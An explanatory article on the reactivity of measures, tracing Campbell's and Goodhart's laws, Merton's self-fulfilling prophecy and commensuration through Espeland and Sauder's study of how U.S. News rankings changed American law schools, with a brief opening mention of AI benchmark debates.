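# Reactivity of measures: its roots in Campbell, Goodhart, Merton and commensuration, and its use in debates about AI metrics

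## What is reactivity, and how did Espeland and Sauder study it?

Reactivity is people's tendency to change their behavior because someone is observing, evaluating or measuring them. Psychologists first used the term for a problem in experiments, where an experimenter can change people's behavior by observing it. In 2007 two American sociologists, Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, used it to explain how a magazine's ranking of law schools had changed the schools. Their framework borrows from older ideas about numbers and expectations. It is also related to the "laws" of the psychologist Donald Campbell and the economist Charles Goodhart, both of which concern measures that stop working once people act on them. Writers on artificial intelligence now draw on the same ideas when they argue about benchmarks, the fixed sets of scored tasks that people use to compare AI systems.

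Suppose a town council wants to know how much good its library does. It can't measure that directly, so it counts the loans made each year. The number of loans is a *measure*, a number produced by a set procedure. It is also a *proxy*, because it stands in for a quantity that the council can't measure. Its *validity* is how well it captures that quantity. The validity is fairly high in a town where people come to borrow novels, but low in one where they come to keep warm or use the computers.

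Now suppose the council announces that next year's budget will depend on the loan count. Librarians who used to help a child choose one book send her home with six. One branch starts opening on Sundays. A clerk at another branch borrows a shelf of atlases in his own name and returns them on Monday. These changes are all reactivity, but only some of them are bad. Opening on Sundays raises the count by serving more people, while borrowing the atlases is *gaming*, which means improving a number without improving the thing it stands for.

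### From a fault to a subject

Campbell gave the idea a technical definition in a 1957 paper, *Factors Relevant to the Validity of Experiments in Social Settings*, where he called a measure reactive if it modifies the phenomenon under study. The weigh-in at the start of a weight-loss trial can prompt people to diet before any therapy begins. A microphone on the table alters a group's conversation, and an observer in a classroom may alter how the teacher keeps order. Campbell's definition also covered the effect of practice. People new to intelligence tests could score as much as three to five points higher the second time, with no teaching in between.

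Reactivity makes it hard for an experimenter to separate the effect of the measurement from the effect of the treatment. If people in a weight-loss trial are weighed at the start and then lose weight, either the therapy or the weigh-in may be the cause. Even if the therapy works for people who were weighed first, it may do nothing for people who weren't. An untreated group that is also weighed addresses the first problem by showing how much weight people lose from weighing alone. To address the second, a researcher needs four randomly assigned groups. Two are weighed at the start and two are not, and one group in each pair receives the therapy. If the therapy takes off five kilos among the people weighed at the start and only two among the rest, the weigh-in increased the therapy's effect. Campbell's general advice was to use nonreactive measures wherever possible.

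Marchionni, Zahle and Godman (2024) report in *Reactivity in the human sciences* that philosophers of science have moved from the traditional view that reactivity always undermines a study to the view that it only sometimes does. They cite an argument by María Jiménez-Buedo and Francesco Guala about participants who pick up the experimenter's cues and follow the norm they think she expects. This is reactivity, but if the same norm operates outside the laboratory, the experiment still shows how people behave under it, as long as the experimenter knows which norm she has triggered.

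Even the tolerant view is about how reactivity affects research. Espeland and Sauder studied how it affects the people and organisations being measured, and why. They could not use a design that removed the reactions, because the reactions were what they were studying. They also took the concept out of the laboratory, studying how deans and admissions officers with budgets to spend reacted to being measured by a commercial magazine.

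### The law school study

*U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. At the time of the study, about two-fifths of a school's score came from reputation surveys of academics, lawyers and judges. A quarter came from selectivity, mainly entering students' grades and their scores on the LSAT, the standard admission test. A fifth came from graduates' employment and their results on the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers. The rest came from resources, such as spending and the student-teacher ratio. The magazine applied the same formula to every school, including those that saw their mission as training lawyers for public service.

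In the interview *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Espeland and Sauder tell José Ossandón how their project began. Espeland had long been interested in quantification, and a colleague who had once been a law school dean mentioned to her how much the rankings were affecting the schools. The rankings were new enough that people who had worked there for a long time could still compare life before and after them. Sauder came to the subject from the study of status and saw a formal pecking order replacing an informal one.

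Espeland and Sauder carried out 136 open-ended interviews in two waves, 66 and then 70, and visited seven schools. Their interviewees came from 70 of the country's roughly 190 law schools. They published the results in 2007 as *Rankings and Reactivity* in the *American Journal of Sociology*.

Espeland and Sauder acknowledged the limits of their interview evidence. The questions in an open-ended interview follow the conversation, so different people answered different questions. If some interviewees didn't mention scholarships, it may be only because nobody asked them, so any count of answers is rough. They had also studied only one ranking in one field. Strong effects were probably easier to find there because a single ranking dominated the field. Business schools, by contrast, appear in several competing rankings, so a dean whose school does badly in one can cite another.

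Espeland recalls that several people she and Sauder approached admired the project but refused to let anyone study their own school, because they were anxious about the effects of being studied. The schools that agreed may differ from the ones that refused, and nobody can now check how. The study also had no comparison group of similar schools that the magazine didn't rank. The case that the ranking caused the changes therefore rests on the memories of people who had worked both with and without it, on their own explanations of what they did, and on how closely the changes match the ranking formula, which is the strongest evidence of the three.

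### What the schools did

From their interviews, Espeland and Sauder developed a framework that separates the mechanisms of reactivity from its effects. Mechanisms are the processes by which a published number comes to influence people's thinking. The two mechanisms are the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which an expectation helps to bring about the conditions that confirm it, and commensuration, which turns different qualities into quantities on a common metric. Espeland and Sauder sort the effects into the movement of resources, the redefinition of work, and gaming.

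The median LSAT score of the entering class counted in the ranking formula, and schools could spend money to raise it. Espeland and Sauder found schools moving scholarship funds towards applicants with high scores, as "merit" aid, and away from students in need. Replacing a very low-scoring entrant with a somewhat better one who is still below the median has no effect on the published figure, while admitting a few more students just above the target can raise it. An admissions office working to the formula therefore has a strong reason to care whether an applicant's score is above or below the target.

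Schools also spent money on glossy brochures, which they sent to people who might fill in the reputation surveys. Schools might have competed for high scorers anyway, but a mailing to professors at rival institutions has little purpose except to raise a survey score, so the brochures are clearer evidence of the ranking's influence. The complaint about scholarships has lasted longer. 2Civility's *U.S. News & World Report Amends Law School Rankings Amid Boycott* lists it among the reasons that schools later gave for refusing to supply data. They said the ranking encouraged them to favour wealthy students by tying aid to test scores instead of need.

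The ranking also changed some people's jobs. Because the formula counted the share of graduates who were employed, careers offices had to find out where their graduates had gone, including the ones who did not answer letters. Staff traced graduates in hours they might have spent advising students or talking to employers. Nobody needed to order this, because an office that placed its graduates well but lost track of them would look worse in the table than one that placed them badly but kept track of them.

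In the 2021 interview, Sauder says that some of the associate deans who had to gather such figures knew colleagues who had lost their jobs because their numbers were too low. He adds that people who were good at managing numbers were taking over the posts. Espeland heard from several people that candidates for dean must explain in job interviews what they will do about the rankings or, more politely, about the school's reputation. This kind of reactivity is slower than one person's adjustment to being watched, and it can happen without any incumbent changing their behaviour, because the school can appoint someone else.

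Espeland and Sauder had evidence of gaming beyond testimony. Law schools reported their median LSAT scores to both the magazine that ranked them and the American Bar Association, which accredits them. In 1995, 29 of 177 schools gave the magazine a higher median than they gave the accreditor, and 13 did the next year. The 1995 share, about one in six, is high for a figure any registrar can look up. Fully proving intent would require comparing these cases with those in which the magazine received the lower median, because clerical errors are as likely to lower a number as to raise it. But schools had an obvious motive to err upwards with the magazine and good reason to be careful with the association, which could withdraw their accreditation.

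The fall from 29 to 13 is only slightly reassuring, because outright misreporting is the easiest form of gaming to stop. Anyone who holds both figures can catch it. Other forms leave no discrepancy, because every figure the school reports is true. For example, a school could place applicants with low scores in a part-time programme, whose students the magazine left out of the median for years, or give its own unemployed graduates short-term jobs around the date of the employment count.

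Gaming is also less distinct from the other effects than it appears in the list. A school that uses scholarships to raise its median LSAT score does enrol students with higher scores. Whether this counts as gaming or improvement depends on how much one thinks the LSAT reveals about a future lawyer, and on what happened to the students who would otherwise have received the money.

### Describing and holding to account

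Espeland and Sauder stress that whether reactivity to a ranking is bad depends on the ranking's purpose. If the ranking is meant to describe law schools, reactivity is harmful, as it was for Campbell, because a reader of the table cannot tell whether a rise in a school's median reflects a stronger pool of applicants, a redirected scholarship budget or a new part-time programme. But reactivity is the aim of a ranking meant to make law schools answer to the public, and such a ranking would have failed if it changed nothing at any school.

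People who commission public measures usually want them both to inform outsiders and to make organisations work on what is measured. They cannot fully have both, because the harder an organisation works on a figure, the less outsiders can learn from it about everything else the organisation does.

The magazine has claimed both purposes in the same statement. When Yale and Harvard announced in November 2022 that they would withdraw from the ranking, the magazine's chief executive, Eric Gertler, replied that it would keep giving students accurate information and that law schools must be "held accountable", according to Fortune (2022). Harvard's dean, John Manning, had objected to the ranking's "methodology and incentives", which covers both how it describes schools and what that description makes people do.

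Marchionni and colleagues separate two common definitions of reactivity. On the first, reactivity occurs when people's awareness of being studied influences their behaviour or attitudes. On the second, it occurs when the research affects them in ways the researcher did not intend. If the second definition is applied to rankings, a school that improves its teaching because the magazine hoped schools would improve is not showing reactivity, since the effect was intended. Espeland and Sauder count both intended and unintended changes, which leaves room for a measure to do some good, although the cases they describe at length are mostly of harm.

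### The framework and the ranking since 2007

Espeland and Sauder gave different answers when asked in 2021 how the framework had held up. Espeland thought that it still captured the interaction between measurers and measured, but that it "underplays" how far numbers help to produce the object they measure. The "T14" may illustrate what she had in mind. American lawyers use the name for the fourteen law schools that for decades filled the top places in the rankings. No regulator created the group and the schools never formed an association, yet applicants and employers came to treat membership as a fact about a school. The rankings created part of the schools' standing, so it is an understatement to say that the schools *reacted* to a measurement of it.

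Sauder objected to Ossandón's word "model". He thinks of self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration as concepts, the most powerful mechanisms that he and Espeland could see emerging from their data, with room for others. This more modest claim helps researchers decide where to look, but it doesn't give testable predictions, as a model would, of when a measure will mostly move money and when it will mostly produce gaming. Sauder also pointed out that he and Espeland had studied the rankings near their beginning, while people were still adjusting. He wondered whether deans who have never known a time without rankings still feel torn between a school's ranking and their own judgement of it, and called that an empirical question.

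In 2021 Espeland saw no sign of anything meaningfully disrupting the rankings, and the boycott that began a year later has largely proved her right. More than 60 schools eventually joined Yale and Harvard, according to Bloomberg Government's *Stanford Law Knocks Yale Off #1 Ranking for the First Time* (2026), and *U.S. News* changed its formula so that it no longer needed their cooperation. Schools that withdrew kept their places in the table, as TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools That Boycotted The U.S. News Rankings* (2025) shows. Graduates' jobs and bar results now make up 58% of the score. In April 2026 Stanford ranked first alone, Yale tied for second, and Cornell and Boston College each climbed five places, according to ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings*. A 2026 analysis on TaxProf Blog treats the rankings since 2023 as effectively a separate system from those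 of 1990 to 2022, with more movement from year to year. It also argues that the T14, the traditional group of top 14 schools, no longer exists and proposes a T11 instead.

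## How does reactivity differ from Campbell's law and Goodhart's law?

Nearly twenty years after his paper on experiments, Campbell returned to the damage that measurement can do, this time in public policy. American agencies were by then paying for large evaluations of schooling, policing and welfare. Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) is mostly practical advice on running them, including how to handle random assignment, missing data and administrators who resist evaluation. Campbell's law comes from a few pages in the paper on what happens to a statistic once people start making decisions with it.

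### Campbell's two pessimistic laws

Campbell proposed two "pessimistic laws", which he claimed only for the United States. Both concern the use of a quantitative social indicator, such as the unemployment rate, in public decisions. The first is that the more an indicator is used this way, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". The second is that heavier use also makes it more likely "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, a police force that leaves burglaries out of its records makes the burglary count inaccurate. If it starts going easy on burglars to improve its figures, the public also loses some justice.

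Campbell took his evidence seriously but admitted that it was "predominantly anecdotal". He began with votes and census figures in Chicago. Voting had elaborate precautions against fraud, while the census had few, and those were easy to evade. Yet people in the region distrusted the vote counts and trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had a reason to tamper with them. Until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions, and for decades politicians had even neglected their constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each count.

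Campbell's comparison of voting statistics and the census in Chicago separates the effect of measuring people from the effect of using the measure. Residents knew that census takers were counting them, so if observation alone corrupted statistics, the census should have been corrupted too. It did undercount young black men, which is a failure of validity, but Campbell does not attribute the undercount to tampering. The comparison's weakness is that he relies on the two statistics' reputations and gives no rates of false votes or false census returns.

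In Campbell's police example, some departments were judged by their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. A department can raise this rate by solving more crimes or by recording fewer. Citing the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, Campbell reports that officers left complaints unrecorded, or recorded them only after solving the crime. Nobody else kept a list of complaints, so outsiders could hardly check. Plea bargaining also distorted the rate. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, and the more he confessed to, the lighter it might be. Skolnick believed that many of these men were confessing to crimes they had not committed. Each false confession raised the clearance rate and presumably closed the file on a burglary that someone else had committed.

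In Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, private contractors taught children who had fallen behind at school. Their pay depended on how much each pupil's test score rose. An outside evaluator found that they were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test, and they had delivered it. If the contract did define the goal that way, their defence fails only because everyone else had understood the score as a proxy for learning.

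Campbell concluded that achievement tests may be good indicators "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence". Once the score becomes the goal of teaching, he thought, the tests lose their value as indicators and the teaching gets worse. He also passed on rumours of ways to inflate measured gains without manipulating the final test. A contractor could give the opening test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains looked bigger. He could also teach only the lowest scorers, some of whom had just had a bad day and would score higher next time regardless of the teaching.

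Campbell's paper gives an example from the Vietnam War. Early American estimates of enemy casualties were unbelievably large and impossible to verify, so the military replaced them with a more careful measure, a count of bodies left on the battlefield. Commanders then used the body count to judge battalions, and having bodies to count became an aim in itself. Campbell blamed this practice for Lieutenant Calley's part in the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of villagers. He offers no evidence about what the soldiers were thinking, so this is a guess about motive. His general point doesn't depend on that guess. Counting bodies made it harder to invent casualties, but a unit could still raise its figure by killing civilians.

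Campbell suggested remedies but had no solution. He wanted evaluations to include watchdogs from the start, like the outside evaluator who had exposed the Texarkana contractors and the teachers' union in a later experiment in Seattle. He wanted researchers to find out why some indicators, such as the cost-of-living index, seemed fairly immune. He also thought evaluators should assess only policies, not individual people, partly because administrators whose careers are at stake will sabotage the evaluation. A magazine that ranks schools can't follow that advice, because it has to assess each school by name.

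Campbell and many others assumed that it would help to use several indicators and admit that each was imperfect. Campbell noted that V. F. Ridgway, who wrote about the harmful effects of performance measures in 1956, doubted this. There is good reason to share Ridgway's doubt, because people judged on five numbers still have to choose which to work on, and they can still neglect anything the numbers don't measure. The law school ranking combined many indicators, and schools worked on several of them at once.

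### Goodhart and the money supply

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England, and his law was originally about money. Central banks could not set inflation directly, so they hoped to control it through the stock of money, assuming that people hold money in a steady relation to their incomes. The simplest form of this relation is M = kY, where M is the stock of money, Y is the country's total income in pounds and k is a constant estimated from past figures. Suppose k is 0.4. If the central bank holds M at £40 billion, income should be about £100 billion. But if k rises to 0.5, the same £40 billion corresponds to an income of only £80 billion, and a central bank still using the old k would overestimate income by £20 billion. The equations economists used also included interest rates, because people hold less cash when they can earn more elsewhere.

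Goodhart and his colleague Andrew Crockett found in 1970 that the British relation was quite stable. L. D. Price, another economist at the Bank, then judged such equations accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche later quoted that verdict in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* and re-examined it in light of what had happened since.

In 1971 the British authorities lifted controls on bank lending that had been in place almost continuously since 1939. They planned to control the money supply through interest rates instead, and the Bank of England used Goodhart's findings as one argument for the change. Banks, now free to compete, offered much higher interest on large deposits. It may even have become profitable for some borrowers to deposit the money they borrowed. Broad money, which includes deposits that earn interest, grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than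 incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart's equation failed within a couple of years of his estimating it. He called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the paper in which he first stated the law.

The failure of one equation proves little, since these were years of high inflation, an oil shock and a property boom, and critics blamed the Bank for lax policy. The equation for narrow money, which leaves out most interest-bearing deposits, kept working in Britain. Goodhart was struck that in most developed countries, the equation that failed worst was for whichever kind of money the central bank had chosen to rely on.

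Luck could account for part of this pattern. Goodhart explains in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that each country tended to choose the kind of money that had so far shown the steadiest relation to incomes. The best performer in any group has usually been partly lucky and tends to do less well afterwards. But losing that luck would bring the chosen measure back towards the average, not make it the worst in the group, so the pattern suggests that relying on a measure helped weaken its relation to incomes.

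Goodhart presented "Goodhart's Law" as a joke at a conference in Sydney in 1975. He said that a regularity seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* he calls it a throwaway line based on limited observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, a more theoretical argument by the economist Robert Lucas that a change of policy changes people's behaviour, so equations estimated under the old policy stop working. Goodhart adds that officials who have set a target want to report success, and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so. If he is right, Campbell's watchdogs should not work for the people who chose the indicator.

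Margaret Thatcher's government, elected in 1979, provided another example. It built its economic strategy around a target for broad money, although Goodhart and others at the Bank warned that broad money's relation to incomes was not reliable enough. An existing scheme limited the growth of banks' interest-bearing deposits, and the banks had found ways to arrange credit that kept it out of the figures. When the government ended the scheme in the summer of 1980, much of this business came back into the figures. Broad money rose by nearly 5% in a month, when the Bank had forecast a little over 2%. It kept growing fast for several years, but incomes did not surge with it.

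### From money to measures

Social scientists, mostly in Britain, began to use Goodhart's joke seriously, which he had not expected. Keith Hoskin applied it to accountability in a 1996 essay. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern credited Hoskin when she gave the law its popular form in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper about the spread of audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." By audit, she meant the growing apparatus for inspecting the universities' teaching, research and administration. Her example was the 2.1, the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get a 2.1, the less it shows about any one of them.

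Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but it has a different meaning. Goodhart was describing a relation between two quantities, money and income, which could break down even when statisticians counted every pound of broad money correctly. Strathern's version involves only one quantity, which stops being a good measure. It also omits Goodhart's "tend to", so a measure used as a target now seems certain to fail.

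Later writers have broadened Goodhart's law further. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, defines it as the observation that "measuring something inherently changes user behaviour". The Cambridge mathematician Michael McIntyre (2000) compares it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, on the grounds that measuring a system usually disturbs it. Both describe reactivity. In Goodhart's case, the Bank had good statistics on money and a stable equation, and the trouble began when it changed its policy because of the equation. He never suggested that counting money had disturbed it.

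Campbell probably has the better claim to priority. He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, a year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney, although he did not publish it until December 1976. The 1974 date settles the order only if that version already included his law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence". *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) says that Campbell noticed the problem first and Goodhart noticed it independently, and cites a paper by Rodamar on the subject. Neither man was the first to see the problem. Campbell cites Ridgway's essay and 1950s studies of Soviet factories, which made their heaviest products when planners judged output by weight.

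Espeland and Sauder seem to have built on neither law. In their 2007 article they cite Campbell's 1957 paper and some of his other work on research methods, but not his 1976 paper. They never name Goodhart, and they quote the slogan about measures and targets from a 1996 article by Strathern, an anthropologist of universities. They may have read works they didn't cite, but their references suggest that they took the idea of reactivity from Campbell's work on experiments and knew Goodhart's law only in Strathern's version.

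### Two pupils and a test

An invented example shows how the ideas differ. Asha and Ben take a maths test that measures competence perfectly. Asha's competence is 70 and Ben's is 50, so they score 70 and 50. The school then announces that it will pay teachers according to their students' results. Before the next test, Ben's teacher drills him on likely questions, which adds 30 points to his score but nothing to his competence. Asha's teacher carries on as usual. Asha now scores 70 and Ben 80, so a college that uses the scores to pick the better mathematician will pick the wrong one.

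Goodhart's law describes this failure, in which scores stopped tracking competence once the school relied on them. The pupils' order reversed only because the coaching was unequal. If both had gained 30 points, their scores of 100 and 80 would still rank them correctly, but Ben would clear a pass mark of 75 that he ought to miss. The harm coaching does to the measure therefore depends on whether people use the scores to compare pupils or to certify them.

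The drilling also took time away from ordinary lessons. Suppose those lessons would have raised Ben's competence to 58 by the day of the test, but because of the drilling it stayed at 50. The eight points of lost learning are the harm that Campbell's law describes to the process being monitored, and they are separate from the error in his score. If the teacher had instead spent five minutes giving Ben the answers, his score would have been misleading, but he would have learned as much as usual. Conversely, a school that drops music to make room for more maths may get accurate maths scores while its pupils miss out on learning to sing.

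Nobody coached Asha, and her score is as accurate as it was before. But when the school publishes the results, she sees her name below Ben's, decides she is no good at maths and gives it up. She has changed her behaviour because of a measurement, without trying to raise any score. This is reactivity, and neither law describes it well.

### Reactions by people with no score to raise

Most of Campbell's cases are also cases of reactivity. The police officers and the Texarkana contractors behaved as they did because someone was going to judge them by a number. In Goodhart's own case, British banks raised their deposit rates in 1972 and 1973 because the authorities had lifted the lending controls and the banks wanted customers. They would have done the same if no one had been measuring the deposits. The relation between money and income still broke down, so Goodhart's law can apply where there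 is little or no reactivity. By 1980, however, the banks were arranging credit to stay under a limit on a measured quantity, which was reactivity.

Reactivity can also leave a measure accurate. A weigh-in that prompts people to diet still records their weight correctly. Reactivity is therefore not a general theory that includes the two laws as special cases. The three overlap when people under pressure from a measure change what they do in ways that distort the measure or harm the work.

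Unlike Espeland and Sauder's framework, Campbell's law makes a testable prediction: an indicator should become more corrupted as the stakes of its use rise. A researcher can test this by comparing the same indicator before and after someone attaches money to it.

Espeland and Sauder instead explain how a measure can have influence without authority. In Campbell's and Goodhart's examples, someone in charge uses the number: a school district pays contractors according to it, or a central bank sets policy by it. *U.S. News* could neither fund a law school nor close one. Its ranking mattered because applicants, employers and others believed it, and most of these people had no score of their own to improve. *Engines of Anxiety*, Espeland and Sauder's later book, traces the effects of rankings on how employers select applicants as well as on how deans spend money. An employer who stops interviewing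 at a school that has fallen in the ranking has changed her mind about the school. She isn't gaming a measure or trying to meet a target, and the dean feels pressure only because people like her have changed their minds. "Corruption pressures" is a fair name for what the dean then faces, but it doesn't explain why a magazine's ranking changed the employer's mind. To explain that, Espeland and Sauder drew on mechanisms from other parts of sociology.

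## What did Espeland and Sauder take from Merton and from the study of commensuration?

Espeland and Sauder took from the American sociologist Robert Merton the idea that acting on a false belief can make it true. An employer who stops interviewing at a law school because its rank has fallen may be wrong about the school. But if enough employers do the same, fewer of its graduates find jobs, good applicants go elsewhere, and the school becomes as weak as the employers thought. Espeland and Sauder used work on commensuration, some of it Espeland's own, to explain why a single number could change an employer's mind.

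### Merton's bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described an imaginary bank that is flourishing in 1932 when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour withdraw their savings, and the growing queues persuade others to do the same until the bank is ruined. The rumour was false when it started, but the withdrawals made it true because no bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once.

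Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads to new behaviour, which then makes it true. The falsehood mattered to him because the outcome later seems to confirm it. If a false rumour of insolvency makes a bank fail, whoever started the rumour can cite the failure as proof that he was right all along. Merton called this a "reign of error".

Merton cared more about racism than about banks. White trade unionists of his day kept black workers out of their unions, claiming that black workers were strikebreakers. Thousands of black workers, shut out of the unions and many jobs, took work from employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to prove the unionists right. Merton argued that the exclusion came first, because black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries whose unions had begun to admit black workers.

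Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed research on how often false beliefs come true in this way. He found little evidence that runs often brought down solvent banks, even in the Chicago panic of 1932, the setting of Merton's story. The banks that failed in the 1930s were already in a different financial state from those that survived. Solvent banks could survive because they kept the confidence of large depositors, who knew more about the banks' finances. Experiments in schools show that teachers' false beliefs have a modest effect. Early in the school year, experimenters told teachers that certain pupils, in fact chosen at random, had special promise. About 63% of those pupils later did better on an IQ test than the median pupil in the comparison group, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

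Espeland and Sauder kept Merton's idea of the self-fulfilling prophecy but dropped his condition that the belief be false at first. Their definition covers any reaction that confirms the expectations built into a measure, or that makes the measure more valid by encouraging people to conform to it. This suits rankings better because no audit can show which of two law schools is really 17th, whereas an auditor could have shown that Merton's bank was solvent. Biggs avoids the same difficulty by calling the starting belief "false or arbitrary". A belief is arbitrary if a different one would have produced a different outcome.

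The looser definition also includes cases that Biggs would exclude. He counts something as a self-fulfilling prophecy only if at least some of the people involved think their belief merely reflects the facts, when it has helped to create them. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to, but they know this is the only reason, so Biggs doesn't count it. A dean who knowingly remakes her school to fit a ranking formula also understands what is happening, but Espeland and Sauder count her case.

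### Four ways for a ranking to come true

The most direct way is through outside audiences, such as applicants and employers. Schools' overall scores are so close that a tiny change in one measure can move a school many places, and readers see the rank. Most of them have little other information. Stake and Alexeev point out that applicants are about to spend a huge sum and years of effort on a legal education, yet almost none of them has any personal knowledge of its quality. Applicants have no equivalent of the large depositors who knew which banks were sound. Sauder and Ryon Lancaster, in *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006), found that the rankings affected both applicants' decisions and schools' admissions decisions.

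Biggs describes an online experiment by Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts that isolates the effect of belief. Users of a music site could see how often other people had downloaded each song. Partway through, the experimenters secretly reversed the figures for some users, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. Songs that had been at the bottom then gained downloads and those that had been at the top lost them, although the very best songs gradually climbed back. A law school would probably find it harder to recover, because losing its strongest applicants weakens its class, whereas losing downloads doesn't make a song any worse.

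This influence may now be fading. Above the Law's *Students Just Don't Care About U.S. News Law School Rankings Anymore* (2024) suggests that applicants respond to the rankings less than they used to, and that changes to the formula have made the rankings a poorer guide to prestige. If so, the loop is weakening, because it depends on people believing in the rankings.

A ranking can also influence later rankings through the reputation surveys. The magazine sent its academic survey to four people at each school: the dean, the dean of academic affairs, the head of the appointments committee and the most recently tenured professor. Few of them are likely to have known much about every other school. If they relied on last year's ranking to judge schools they didn't know well, the magazine was partly measuring the effect of its own earlier rankings.

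The evidence on this conflicts. Richard Schmalbeck argued in 1998 that law schools' reputations were durable and that the rankings had done little to change them. Jeffrey Stake found in 2006 that earlier ranks did influence later reputation scores, which he called an echo effect. Stability alone can't settle the question, because when ranks hardly move, reputations will hardly move either, whichever one influences the other. Schools whose rank changed for reasons unrelated to their reputation would be more informative. There should now be plenty of these, since Frye and Ryan report that *U.S. News* changed its method in ways that sent schools "bouncing up and down the rankings".

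Money can have the same effect. Some universities considered a law school's rank when setting its budget. A school that fell could then lose funds, and because the ranking formula counted spending per student, it might fall again. But a university might instead give a falling school extra money, and the school might recover. A published rank therefore doesn't always push a school further in the direction it is already moving. Merton called a prediction that defeats itself a "suicidal prophecy" and set it aside.

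Finally, schools can come to resemble the criteria. The magazine's formula gave no credit for good teaching, educational equity or ties to a local community, so a school that had focused on these had a reason to shift its effort towards test scores and spending. As schools gave up unmeasured qualities that had set them apart, a single formula suited them all better, which is partly why the ranking became a more valid description of law schools.

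### Two equal schools

A ranking can create the difference it reports. In an invented example, two law schools, Alder and Birch, are equally good. Each deserves 70 out of 100 on all four parts of the magazine's old formula, which weighted reputation at 40%, selectivity at 25%, graduates' placement at 20% and resources at 15%, so both should total 70. But the reputation survey happens to reach one more admirer of Alder, which raises Alder's reputation score to 71. That one point of noise adds 0.4 to Alder's total, so Alder ranks above Birch with 70.4.

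Applicants with offers from both schools now tend to choose Alder. The next year its selectivity score rises to 72 and Birch's falls to 68. If the survey repeats its error, the totals are:

Alder: 0.40 × 71 + 0.25 × 72 + 0.20 × 70 + 0.15 × 70 = 70.9

Birch: 0.40 × 70 + 0.25 × 68 + 0.20 × 70 + 0.15 × 70 = 69.5

The gap has grown from 0.4 to 1.4. If the survey error is corrected in the third year and both schools get 70 for reputation, Alder still leads by 1.0. That lead is a real difference between the schools, and it is two and a half times as large as the 0.4 gap the error caused.

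The loop doesn't always amplify a difference. Once the survey error is gone, Alder needs a lead of 1.6 points in selectivity to keep its overall lead at 0.4. If applicants respond too weakly to produce that, the overall lead shrinks and may disappear over several years. So whether real rankings magnify or damp noise depends on how strongly people react to small differences in rank.

Goodhart's law in its popular form predicts that a measure will lose accuracy once people use it as a target. Here the measure becomes more accurate. The first table wrongly put Alder ahead, while the third correctly shows that Alder has the better-qualified students, and nobody coached a student or misreported a figure. People relied on the number as much in this case as in Goodhart's, so reliance alone doesn't determine what happens to accuracy. Accuracy falls when people game the number, as Ben's teacher did,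 but it can rise when their reactions change the thing being measured to match the number.

Merton called the validity of a self-fulfilling prophecy "specious", so he would not have been impressed by this gain in accuracy. A reader of the third table learns something true about the two schools' students, but will probably take it as a sign that Alder was always the better school. Whether Alder is the better school even now depends on how well its students' grades and test scores reflect the education it offers.

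### Putting schools on one scale

The applicants in this example had to accept that Alder and Birch could be compared using a single number. Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define commensuration as comparing different things using a common metric. Price is the most familiar example. A haircut and a bag of coal have little in common, but anyone can say which costs more. Cost-benefit analysis does the same for things nobody sells, such as an hour saved on a journey or a valley lost under a reservoir. Weighing two sacks of flour is measurement but hardly commensuration, because the sacks were already the same kind of thing.

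Espeland and Stevens treat commensuration as a form of power. Whoever chooses the metric influences which considerations count and how much of one thing makes up for the loss of another. People who call something incommensurable are rejecting that kind of trade-off. This can protect what they value, but it can also lead decision-makers to ignore them when every other argument comes with a number.

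Espeland had seen such a dispute in Arizona, where a proposed dam threatened to move Yavapai people off their ancestral land on the Fort McDowell Reservation. In *Legally Mediated Identity*, she describes how the federal Bureau of Reclamation had to assess the dam's effects under environmental law and adopted a "rational decision framework". Such a framework weighs the loss of land against benefits such as water supply. The Yavapai objected to putting any price on the land. In his review of Espeland's book on the dispute, the political scientist Daniel McCool credits the Yavapai and a group of "number-crunching bureaucrats" with defeating the dam.

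In 2007 Espeland and Sauder applied these ideas to law schools. Commensuration discards information. Espeland (2016), in *Reverse Engineering and Emotional Attachments as Mechanisms Mediating the Effects of Quantification*, notes that few practising lawyers answered the magazine's reputation survey, and that the magazine never revealed how it chose which lawyers to survey. A school's rank doesn't show either fact. It also leaves out most of what a dean could say about her school. Sauder recalls in the interview by Ossandón and colleagues how much this frustrated the people he met.

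Commensuration also puts every school in an exact relation to every other. Sauder says that if he were a dean, he would try to teach people that a change of one place means nothing, while a change of ten may mean something. A numbered list makes this hard to remember, because the gap between 17th and 18th looks like any other gap. The list also makes each school's position depend on what all the others do. Espeland describes deans who feared falling even when their schools were doing well, because a rival might overtake them by doing something the deans thought improper.

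The third effect is that reducing a complicated institution to a number makes people who know it well doubt what the number represents. Espeland found that most people at law schools did not think the rankings were legitimate measures of performance, and she gives this as one reason schools gamed them. An administrator who believes a figure means little has fewer scruples about manipulating it, and any manipulation then gives people better grounds for doubt.

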